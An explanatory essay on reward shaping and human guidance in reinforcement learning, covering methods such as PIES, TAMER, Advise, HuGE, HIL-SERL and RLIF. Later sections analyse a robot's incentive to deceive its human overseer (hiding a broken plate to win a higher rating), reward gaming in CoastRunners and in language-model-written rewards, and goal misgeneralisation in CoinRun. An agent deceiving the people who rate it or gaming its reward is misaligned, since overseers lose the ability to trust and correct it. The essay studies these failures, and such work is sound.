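Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the final values would differ from the original values only by the initial potentials, Φ₀(s, a). If these started at zero, the learner would have nothing to add back. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, they advised the agent to move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus found a loop and got worse with training, while an agent using their method learned faster than one without advice.

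Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake five years later. The remaining term is the potential when the learner acts, Φ_t(s, a), which equals Φ₀(s, a) only on the first step. By the time the advice has had any effect, Φ_t is no longer zero and differs between actions.

If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, the learner maximises the task reward plus the advice, so arbitrary advice can change which policy is optimal. The original experiments did not reveal this flaw because they used only helpful advice.

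Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method on a 2 × 2 grid with a goal worth 1, γ = 0.3, and an adviser who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. A learner that keeps stepping away from the goal and back earns 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10 from advice, more than the 1 for entering the goal. The method failed to settle on the best policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. Adding back the current potential Φ corrected this, but even good advice then slowed learning. Under good advice Φ keeps falling, so the learner adds back a lower value than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the person recommended.

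Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner estimates action values from the task reward and, separately, the long-term value of following the advice. It multiplies the advice value by a weight ξ and picks the action with the highest sum of the two. The weight starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the learner acts on the task reward alone. PIES found the best policy on the small grid even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised learner on the 20 × 20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

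A designer using PIES still has to decide how fast to remove the advice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results by fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't set the rate this way. If the advice lasts too long, too little training time may remain to undo its effects.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

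In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES and several potential-based methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a bonus from an algorithm that rewards unfamiliar states. None of the methods did better than adding the bonus directly to the game's points, even though that bonus can lead an agent to seek out danger because it is novel.

One of these methods gives the agent bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the end. Because later rewards are discounted, the final penalty has to be larger than the bonuses it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier takes a penalty of about 23,000, which is probably one reason the method works poorly in long episodes.

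Forbes and colleagues instead correct a bonus only when it would change which action is best. Suppose action A is worth 5 and action B is worth 3 under the task reward. If the bonuses that follow each action add 1 to A and 2.5 to B, the totals are 6 and 5.5. A is still best, so the method doesn't change the bonuses. If B's bonuses add 4, its total would be 7, so the method reduces them until B's total is just below A's 6.

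The total bonus can therefore differ between actions, which no potential for states allows. Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe bonuses of this sort have no potential-based form. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because their method uses information about the particular environment, namely how much each action is worth. The ideal version assumes exact values, but a real learner has only its own estimates, which can be badly wrong early in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the method nevertheless did better than both the plain bonus and the earlier methods.

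### Potentials and rewards from language models

Writing potentials by hand takes time, and recent work uses AI models to produce them. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave small vision-language models pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They fitted a Bradley–Terry score to the answers and mapped it to a range from 0 to 0.9 to use as the potential. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward on arrival is always positive, even though the potential drops to zero.

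Across seven tasks, only 48% to 75% of the models' preferences were correct, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. One model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image it was. Using the scores as potentials still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the preferences were no better than chance.

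Müller and Kudenko also compared this with an existing method that adds the fitted score directly to the task reward. The direct method helped on two of the five main tasks and interfered with learning on the other three. The accuracy of the answers didn't predict where the direct method would fail. It helped on the window task, where 55% of the answers were right, but interfered with learning on a stove burner task, where 70% were right.

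In another test, in which a robot had to open a door, they replaced the model with an artificial judge whose error rate they could set. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential steered the robot away from the goal, the robot eventually learned the task. It learned more slowly at first than a robot without shaping but later overtook it, perhaps because a consistent push in any direction makes exploration less aimless.

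The same formula now appears in the training of language-model agents that work over many steps. *PGPO* (2026) estimates how promising an intermediate state is from groups of attempts that passed through it, and uses the differences between estimates to assign credit to steps. These estimates play the role of a potential, but the classical theorem covers fixed potentials added to the reward, so it does not by itself guarantee anything about the credit *PGPO* assigns.

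Language models can also write the whole shaping reward as a program, usually without any such constraint. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, much as the bicycle had circled its starting point, and solved the task about 5% of the time. A potential could not have produced this reward, because the shaping rewards would have to cancel out over any walk that ends where it began.

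Without shaping, agents solved the key-and-door task in 2.3% of episodes. With the model's first reward, they solved it in 58.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues then trained an agent briefly on each reward, reported the results to the model along with warnings about common failures, and let it revise the reward program up to three times. Success rose to 97.6%. In a task with lava, however, agents succeeded more often without shaping (64.4%) than with the first reward (38.2%) or the revised one (54.4%).

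Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model in advance what can go wrong. A fixed list of common failures, without a diagnosis of the particular program, raised the success rate on the key-and-door task to 87.6%. In a stricter comparison, where the first attempts had the same list and full documentation, none of the six measured benefits of revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

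The check for circling raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. It sometimes raises false alarms about agents that are still learning. In a small set of reruns on another task, success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched the check off. The check also depends on a measure of success that the language model did not write, and they had to disable it for running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no clear point of success.

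## Demonstrations, advice and directed search

Adding a shaping reward can change the goal unless designers rely on a theorem or take a lot of care. They can avoid this problem by leaving the reward unchanged and using human input only to influence what the learner tries. A person might rate the learner's actions, point out which attempt came closest to the goal, show it a solution or briefly take over the controls. The learner still scores the results by the task reward.

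### Ratings that steer the choice of action

Many of these methods build on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed. A trainer watches the agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove, with repeated presses counting as stronger ratings. TAMER uses these ratings to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer would rate action *a* in state *s*. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

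Unlike other reinforcement learners, which add up future rewards, TAMER does not add up future ratings. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, assume that the trainer has already considered the consequences. On this assumption, a trainer's approval when a robot turns towards a door already reflects what lies behind the door.

On its own, TAMER uses no task reward, so the trainer's ratings define the objective. Its agents typically learn faster than agents that learn from a task reward, but their performance levels off lower. The trainer's skill doesn't necessarily set that limit. *Deep TAMER*, which uses a deep neural network, produced an agent that outperformed its human trainers, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

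Knox and Stone wanted to combine TAMER's fast start with the better final results of a task reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of doing this. Two years later they examined the four most successful ones more closely. Each uses a weight β to control the influence of the ratings:

- *Reward shaping* adds βĤ(s, a) to the task reward.
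- *Q augmentation* adds βĤ(s, a) to the action's estimated value, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.
- *Action biasing* adds βĤ(s, a) to the estimated value only when the agent chooses an action.
- *Control sharing* makes the agent take the action with the highest predicted rating with probability β. Otherwise, the agent chooses as usual.

Suppose a robot at a junction has learned that turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4, but the trainer rates left −1 and right +1. Under action biasing with β = 1, left scores 4 and right scores 5, so the robot turns right. Once β falls below 0.5, it turns left. The ratings affect which turns the robot tries, but it never records them as reward.

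Knox and Stone wanted the task reward alone to define the best behaviour. With reward shaping, it does so only if β eventually falls to zero. They reduced β after every episode for all the methods except Q augmentation, which is nearly equivalent to shaping with potentials for actions, a technique that preserves the best policies. Reducing β also matters for action biasing, because their learner was a version of Sarsa, whose estimates depend on the actions the agent takes next. As long as the ratings influence those actions, they also indirectly influence the estimates.

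Knox and Stone tested the four methods on two standard problems, driving a car up a hill as quickly as possible and balancing a pole on a moving cart. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both TAMER alone and Sarsa alone, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. Action biasing and control sharing did so on both problems. Q augmentation did so only on the pole problem, and by a smaller margin. Reward shaping, even with the best weight they tried, made no significant difference on the pole problem. They concluded that the methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the updates. However, the ratings came from only two trainers for the car problem and one trainer, an author of the paper, for the pole problem.

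In these experiments, the trainer finished before the agent began learning from the task reward. Knox and Stone also built a version that lets a trainer rate the agent at any time. It raises β in situations similar to those the trainer has recently rated and lowers it when the ratings stop, so the agent eventually relies on the task reward alone. With this version, both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa alone, but the results were not statistically significant, as there were only three runs per condition.

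Researchers still add ratings directly to rewards, sometimes with good results. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The agents played bowling, searched a maze for treasure and chased an opponent. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. A neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings and supplied them for another ten minutes after the person left, so the ratings remain part of the objective.

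### Ratings as labels

Biasing a choice with ratings means weighing them against the estimated values, but nobody knows how many points a press of "good" is worth. At the junction, ratings of 1 and −1 could outweigh a difference of 1 between the two turns. In a game where actions differ by hundreds of points, they would hardly matter. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids the conversion by treating "right" and "wrong" as labels for whether an action is the best one.

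Their algorithm, called Advise, counts the labels for each action. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels, and let *C* be the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is best, judged by its own labels alone, is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If *C* is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. An action with no labels stays at 0.5. If *C* is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one best action, so a label that favours one action counts against the others.

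The learner estimates how likely each action is to be best, once from the human's labels and once from the task reward. It multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a person has twice labelled turning left as correct, which gives left a probability of 0.94 and right 0.06, while the estimate from the task reward is 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. The products are about 0.094 for left and 0.053 for right, so the robot turns left 64% of the time. If further experience lowers the reward-based probability for left from 0.1 to 0.01, the robot turns left only 14% of the time.

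The labels do not change the objective, because they never enter the value estimates. But their influence on what the robot tries does not fade on a schedule. If a trainer keeps approving the wrong action, Δ keeps rising, and the robot may almost stop trying the right one.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, with a program in place of the human teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man* and 0.45 in *Frogger*, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for action biasing. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored higher than action biasing in *Frogger* (0.22 compared with 0.09) but lower in *Pac-Man* (0.13 compared with 0.25).

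Across eight combinations of game and feedback quality, Advise never did much worse than the learner without feedback. Control sharing fell below that learner in three combinations, and action biasing and reward shaping in one each. However, Advise was given the teacher's true accuracy. The other methods don't use this figure, and they kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. The teacher was also a program that made random mistakes, whereas a human teacher may repeat the same mistake.

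### Choosing where to explore from

A trainer who rates single actions has to judge them one at a time. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), Torne and colleagues asked people only which of two situations was closer to the goal, and used the answers to choose where the robot should explore next. The designers specify the goal separately, as a state for the robot to reach. Nobody has to write a reward for partial progress. The method repeats four steps:

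1. People compare pairs of states that the robot has already reached. The Bradley–Terry formula turns their answers into an estimated distance *d(s)* from each state to the goal.
2. The program picks one of the visited states, with probability proportional to e^(−αd(s)).
3. The robot returns to that state as well as its current policy allows, and then acts at random for a while.
4. The program trains the policy on everything the robot did, without using the comparisons.

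The number α controls how strongly people's answers influence which state the program picks. If three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, then with α = 1 the program picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With α = 0, it picks each a third of the time.

The last step relies on *relabelling*. Suppose the robot was meant to put a mug on the shelf but left it on a chair. The attempt still shows how to get a mug onto a chair, so the program changes the recorded goal from the shelf to the chair and trains the policy to repeat those actions when the chair is the goal. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, a single network can learn routes to every place the robot has reached. Wrong answers may send the robot to the chair too often, but this only gives it unnecessary practice with chairs. When exploration finally puts a mug on the shelf, the policy can learn that route too.

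Torne and colleagues trained a robot arm in a simulated kitchen to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, using 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries. The participants were recruited among acquaintances, and most were not experts. Each was advised to answer 30 comparisons, which took about two minutes. The robot learned better from their answers than from artificial ones that a program generated from a simple measure of distance. It also learned better than in a second run with 1,670 answers from four people, though the difference could be due to the number of answers rather than the number of people.

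The method also worked on a real robot. The robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers. Training took 20 hours according to the paper's main text and about 30 according to its appendix. The robot learned to draw the letter U in six hours with 150 answers. Both experiments began by training the policy and the distance estimate on five imperfect demonstrations. To train the distance estimate, the program treated later moments in each demonstration as closer to the goal than earlier ones.

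Torne and colleagues ran their noise test in a simulated building with four rooms, using artificial answers. They added random noise of size 1 to the distances used to generate the answers, when the start was only about 1.6 units from the goal. The resulting distance estimate had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. The robot still learned to reach the goal, but lost time exploring around the other two peaks. It also succeeded, again more slowly, when they stopped updating the distance estimate before the robot had found the last room.

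They also compared HuGE with training a reward model on the same kind of answers and then maximising its reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of training. The last column gives PPO's result when its reward was the exact measure used to generate the artificial answers.

| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from answers | Exact measure as reward |
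|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE finished closer to the goal than PPO with the learned reward on every task. Torne and colleagues attribute this to false peaks in the learned reward, where a policy can get stuck. This explanation fits the two navigation tasks, where PPO did well with the exact measure and badly with the learned reward. On the four manipulation tasks, PPO did about as badly with both, so errors in the learned reward can't be the main reason it failed there. The exact measure may have been a poor reward, or PPO may have explored too little. HuGE also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the answers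 differently.

### Demonstrations as data and as a constraint

A demonstration gives the learner a route that ends in a reward, which random exploration may take a very long time to find. In the task with twenty junctions, a single demonstration contains all twenty correct turns.

Q-learning can learn from recorded steps regardless of who chose the actions. Many modern versions store past steps in a *replay memory* and train on them repeatedly, so engineers can put demonstrations there before the robot starts acting. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. If the learner goes through the twenty demonstrated steps once, from last to first, it gives the last step a value of 1 and the first a value of 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, and it then has a complete route to the goal. The demonstrations don't change the reward or the update rule, so if the demonstrator took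 a detour, the learner can still find a shorter route and prefer it.

Engineers can also use demonstrations to train the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues compare DeepMind's AlphaGo, which began by copying expert moves, with its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch. AlphaGo Zero was stronger, so copying was not necessary for strong play.

A permanent penalty for departing from the demonstrations makes them part of the objective, and even a small penalty can change the best policy. Suppose a demonstrator always takes eight steps to the dock, although a direct route takes four. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 0.73 and the detour 0.48. If the designers subtract λ for each step that departs from the demonstration, all four steps of the direct route are penalized, and the discounted penalty is λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) ≈ 3.44λ. The detour becomes the best policy once λ exceeds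 about 0.073. If λ later falls to zero, the direct route becomes best again.

Some methods use demonstrations in both ways. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which DeepMind researchers developed for Atari games, keeps demonstrations in the replay memory throughout training and penalises the network unless its value estimate for the demonstrator's action exceeds every alternative's by a set margin. The replayed steps provide only evidence about the task reward, but the penalty favours the demonstrator's choices even where another action would earn more.

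In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses on real robot arms. They collected 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks: inserting a computer memory card, fitting part of a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. One learner stored the demonstrations in its replay memory. Another used DAPG, which pulled the policy's actions towards the demonstrated ones.

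The replay-memory learner succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card, 0% with the dashboard and 100% with the pan. DAPG achieved 8%, 18% and 72%, close to the 12%, 35% and 46% of a policy that only copied the demonstrations. The pull towards the demonstrations may have kept DAPG from improving on them, as Luo and colleagues argue. But the replay-memory learner never succeeded with the dashboard, so good recorded data and an unconstrained objective aren't always enough.

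### Interventions as data or as reward

That experiment lacked help from a person who could step in during training. An intervention is a short demonstration that begins where the robot has gone wrong, so it covers situations that a flawless demonstrator would never reach. The person's decision to step in also provides information. One robotics method, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), stores the person's actions as data for learning from a task reward, while another, RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), treats the decision to step in as the reward.

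Suppose a robot pushes a memory card towards its slot faster than the operator likes, and the operator takes over and inserts it slowly. HIL-SERL records an example of slow insertion. If the fast movement also works, the robot can still learn to prefer it, because discounting favours earlier success. RLIF penalises the action that led the operator to take over. If the operator keeps taking over, even if only out of nervousness, slow insertion becomes the best policy.

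HIL-SERL uses a classifier to detect task completion from camera images, and gives a reward only on success. To collect training images for the classifier, an operator steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes, producing roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises the robot's training, taking over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

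The system stores demonstrations in one memory and the robot's experience in another, and it draws half the steps in each training batch from each memory. Interventions go into both, so they are sampled often during training. The robot's own steps go only into the experience memory.

In this system, human feedback both defines the objective and guides exploration. The labelled images define success, so a systematic error in them would change the objective. Luo and colleagues collected additional examples to correct the classifier's mistakes. The interventions only guide exploration, because the classifier scores the results the same way whether the robot or the operator was in control.

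HIL-SERL's robots succeeded in all 100 trials on each task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. The hardest task, fitting a timing belt around pulleys, took six hours. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, though for most tasks they had learned from a comparable amount of demonstrations and interventions. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. In a comparison on three tasks, a version of HIL-SERL without demonstrations or interventions never succeeded.

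Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long interventions to complete the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states before the intervention. For example, if the operator always frees a badly stuck card, the robot may learn to assign a high value to positions where the card is stuck. In the successful runs, the operator intervened less and less, and eventually not at all.

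Later systems apply similar ideas to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which combines imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses interventions to help these models avoid unsatisfactory movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the learner's value estimates around the actions people choose, and compares this approach with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations. Such systems use human actions for more than filling a replay memory. The actions remain purely an exploration aid only if the task reward can eventually override their influence.

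RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) needs no task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action, so the best policy is the one that least often makes the operator step in. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late, but one that tries to avoid interventions can learn to stay out of such situations.

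This approach can work even when people are bad at the task themselves, as long as they recognise mistakes. In a simulated hopping task, the expert was a program that scored only about 15 on its own, on a scale where 100 is the reference for expert performance. It usually intervened when its action was better than the learner's by a set margin, according to a separate, more accurate estimate of value. RLIF reached 108, while a method that imitated the expert's corrections reached 25. With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and succeeded in every test. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of tests.

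RLIF did worse in all three simulated tasks when interventions came at random. Its average score fell from 78 to 35 for turning a pen in a robotic hand, from 104 to 67 for walking and from 109 to 91 for hopping. A decline is expected when the interventions define the objective. The hopping score stayed surprisingly high, perhaps because the learner also learned from some initial data and the expert's corrections. In another test, interventions were based on less accurate value estimates, and RLIF's performance fell as those estimates got worse.

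## Is feedback harmless when it only guides the search?

Designers who keep people's feedback out of the objective can hope that human mistakes will cost only time. A tired person gives a robot bad hints, the robot takes longer to learn, and in the end it does the task just as well. The argument for this depends on five premises:

1. The task reward is right, so the policy that earns the most is the one the designers want.
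2. The feedback cannot change which policy is best.
3. Training gets close to the best policy.
4. If several policies are equally good by the task reward, the differences between them don't matter.
5. Only the finished policy matters, not what the robot does while learning.

The premise about feedback can be proved, as it has been for potential-based shaping. The other premises depend on the task, the training budget and where the robot learns, and each has failed in experiments.

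### No gain from fooling the person

Someone who guides a robot also watches it, so the robot's behaviour can influence the feedback. Suppose a kitchen robot breaks a plate and hides the pieces in a cupboard. The person sees a tidy counter and raises the potential of the robot's situation from 0 to 10. Under potential-based shaping, the robot gains nothing from the increase over a whole episode.

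Let *h_t* stand for everything that has happened in the episode up to step *t*, including whatever the robot has done to impress or mislead the person. Let Φ(h_t) be the potential the person assigns at that point. Over an episode of *T* steps, the potentials in between cancel, just as fixed ones do:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(h_T)-\Phi(h_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

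The last step holds because the designers set the potential to zero when the episode ends, and because the person assigned the first potential before the robot did anything, from a history containing only the starting state s₀. The robot's return is therefore its task return minus a constant, however it influences the person's opinion. This result comes from a derivation rather than an experiment. It extends Okudo and Yamada's proof for history-dependent potentials to the case where a person the robot can influence assigns the potential.

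With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the person's opinion rises. If the person finds the pieces at the next step and lowers the potential to 0, the robot loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If the person never finds them, the robot loses a little at every later step, as it would in any state with a high potential, and these losses eventually cancel the 9. If the designers had used the person's score as an ordinary reward, the robot would have earned 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 100.

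The cancellation fails if the reward subtracted for leaving a state doesn't match the reward added for arriving there. This can happen by accident when a learner reuses stored experience. If the person raises a state's potential and the engineers update only the arrival reward in memory, the robot gets the difference as extra reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes this mismatch. Recalculating both rewards with the same potential avoids it, and Müller and Kudenko did this in their experiments with vision-language models. Even then, each update slightly changes the learner's problem.

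People also remember earlier episodes. If the designers let the person's opinion carry over without setting the potential to zero, a robot that ends an episode in high regard keeps the reward for it, so it can gain by fooling the person. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) studies potentials that depend on the whole training history. It proves that in ordinary reinforcement learning, such a potential stops distorting the learned policy in the long run if it has an upper limit and can only rise. The number of different places a robot has ever visited meets both conditions, and once the robot has been nearly everywhere, it has little left to gain. A person's trust doesn't meet both conditions, because the robot can lose it and win it back.

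Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes the gain within that episode. But whatever potential the person now gives the starting state is then subtracted from the next episode's return. A robot trained to maximise reward across many episodes would therefore benefit from making the person give that state a lower potential. Ordinary episodic training creates no such incentive, because it doesn't credit an action with rewards from later episodes.

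The robot gains nothing by hiding the pieces of the plate, and if hiding them takes no extra time and doesn't affect the task, honest and deceptive policies earn the same return. Early in training, the robot may practise deception because it collects the 9 immediately and hasn't yet learned about the losses that follow. Human Guided Exploration avoids this temporary attraction to deception because it uses people's answers only to choose where the robot explores, not to calculate its reward.

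### A good guide to the wrong goal

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if nobody wants that policy. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known example of an unwanted policy in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

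If a person had guided this agent with a potential that rose towards the finish line, the agent might have learned to finish the race sooner. But circling would have outscored finishing by the same margin as before, so with enough training and exploration the agent would still have ended up in the lagoon. Recordings of good races in its replay memory would have had the same limited effect. Accurate hints about where to find targets could even have led it to the lagoon faster.

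Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the circling. The feedback could have done so reliably only by offsetting the points, which would have made it part of the objective. Ratings that only steered exploration could have delayed the discovery of the lagoon, and perhaps kept the agent away from it until training ended.

DeepMind (2020) gives a different diagnosis. It treats the task reward as sound and the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The right repair depends on the diagnosis. If the game had also rewarded finishing quickly, the designers could have turned the target points into a potential and made finishing the best policy again. But in OpenAI's account, all the points came from the targets, so turning them into a potential would have given every policy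 the same return and left the agent with nothing to learn.

### Where training stops

Policy invariance concerns the best policy, but training often stops before reaching it. Okudo and Yamada's experiments show that learners with the same best policies can differ widely in average performance at that point. In a task that required crossing four connected rooms, learners with people's subgoals needed 19 steps on average after 1,000 episodes, and learners without shaping needed 25. Learners whose potential was high only at the subgoals needed 552, although this potential also preserves the best policies. Results in that last group varied enormously between runs, and Okudo and Yamada report no statistically significant difference in final performance.

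In the pick-and-place task, success near the end of training averaged 73% with people's subgoals, 63% without shaping and 53% with random subgoals. These differences were not significant either. Given the theorem, they would probably shrink with more training, but a company with a limited training budget has to use the policy it has when the money runs out.

When rewards are rare, hints that change a robot's chance of first finding the goal can determine whether it learns the task at all. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, some unshaped runs happened upon the goal and quickly learned the best policy, while many others never found it and received no reward throughout training. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of finding the goal in each episode, it has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 episodes. Bad hints that cut the chance per episode to 0.01% reduce this to about 10%. Even if the hints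 only slow learning, a robot limited to 1,000 episodes will probably fail.

An incompetent robot may be less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong goal, but a half-trained robot can still have a dangerous mix of skills. It may learn to lift a pan of hot oil before it learns to keep the pan level, and the hints influence which skill comes first. Designers can't calculate this effect from the invariance theorem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* finds much less theory about how shaping affects learning speed, and most of that theory is for particular methods.

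### When several policies earn the same reward

Even unlimited training doesn't determine which policy a robot learns if several are equally good. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

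Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the one its reward describes. The reward function was correct throughout. The agent's value function gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running in all 114 cases, leaving the place its value function rated highest. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different substitutes for the coin.

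Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the kind of help people give. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they appear more often than rewards.

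Human guidance often consists of this kind of frequent signal about intermediate steps. For example, a person might assign a higher potential to situations where the agent holds more keys. In the training levels, this would leave the best policies unchanged, but it might strengthen the habit of collecting keys for their own sake. This is a conjecture, because Langosco and colleagues' agents received no human feedback.

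More varied training can help an agent distinguish its goal from a location that usually coincides with it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, and an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

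A person who chooses the training levels can specify the goal without changing the reward. Running right is one of the best policies when every coin is at the end of its level, but not when some coins are elsewhere. By the definition used here, choosing the levels counts as specifying the goal, even if the person thinks of it as extra practice.

Rare exceptions may not be enough if training maximises the average score. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of levels. Always running right loses at most 1% of the best average score, so training that gets within 1% of the best may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers minimising worst-case expected *regret*, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. An agent that does this can't neglect the rare levels, where running right may miss the coin. The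 paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not under this alternative. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

The order of training can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and others had two different goals, one after the other. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between these objects. Scores fitted to the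 choices in some pairs predicted which object agents chose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned a reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that has learned to seek crosses can find a black cross by its shape without learning about black. Swapping the two stages could significantly change the final preferences.

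Training with human guidance and then on the task reward alone is also a sequence of stages, so early hints might leave preferences that nothing in later training would remove. But the comparison is loose, because Brown and Young changed the task reward between stages, while an exploration aid leaves it unchanged. The order of the stages also had a modest effect. A predictive model that ignored order did nearly as well as their full model, although one that used only the last stage did worse. They used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so the size of the effect could differ in other experiments.

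### Harm during learning

Mistaken feedback can cause damage during training even if the robot eventually learns a perfect policy. If a person's wrong comparisons lead a robot arm to explore around a shelf of glasses, the arm may break some before the task reward corrects the policy. In a simulator, the same mistakes would only waste time.

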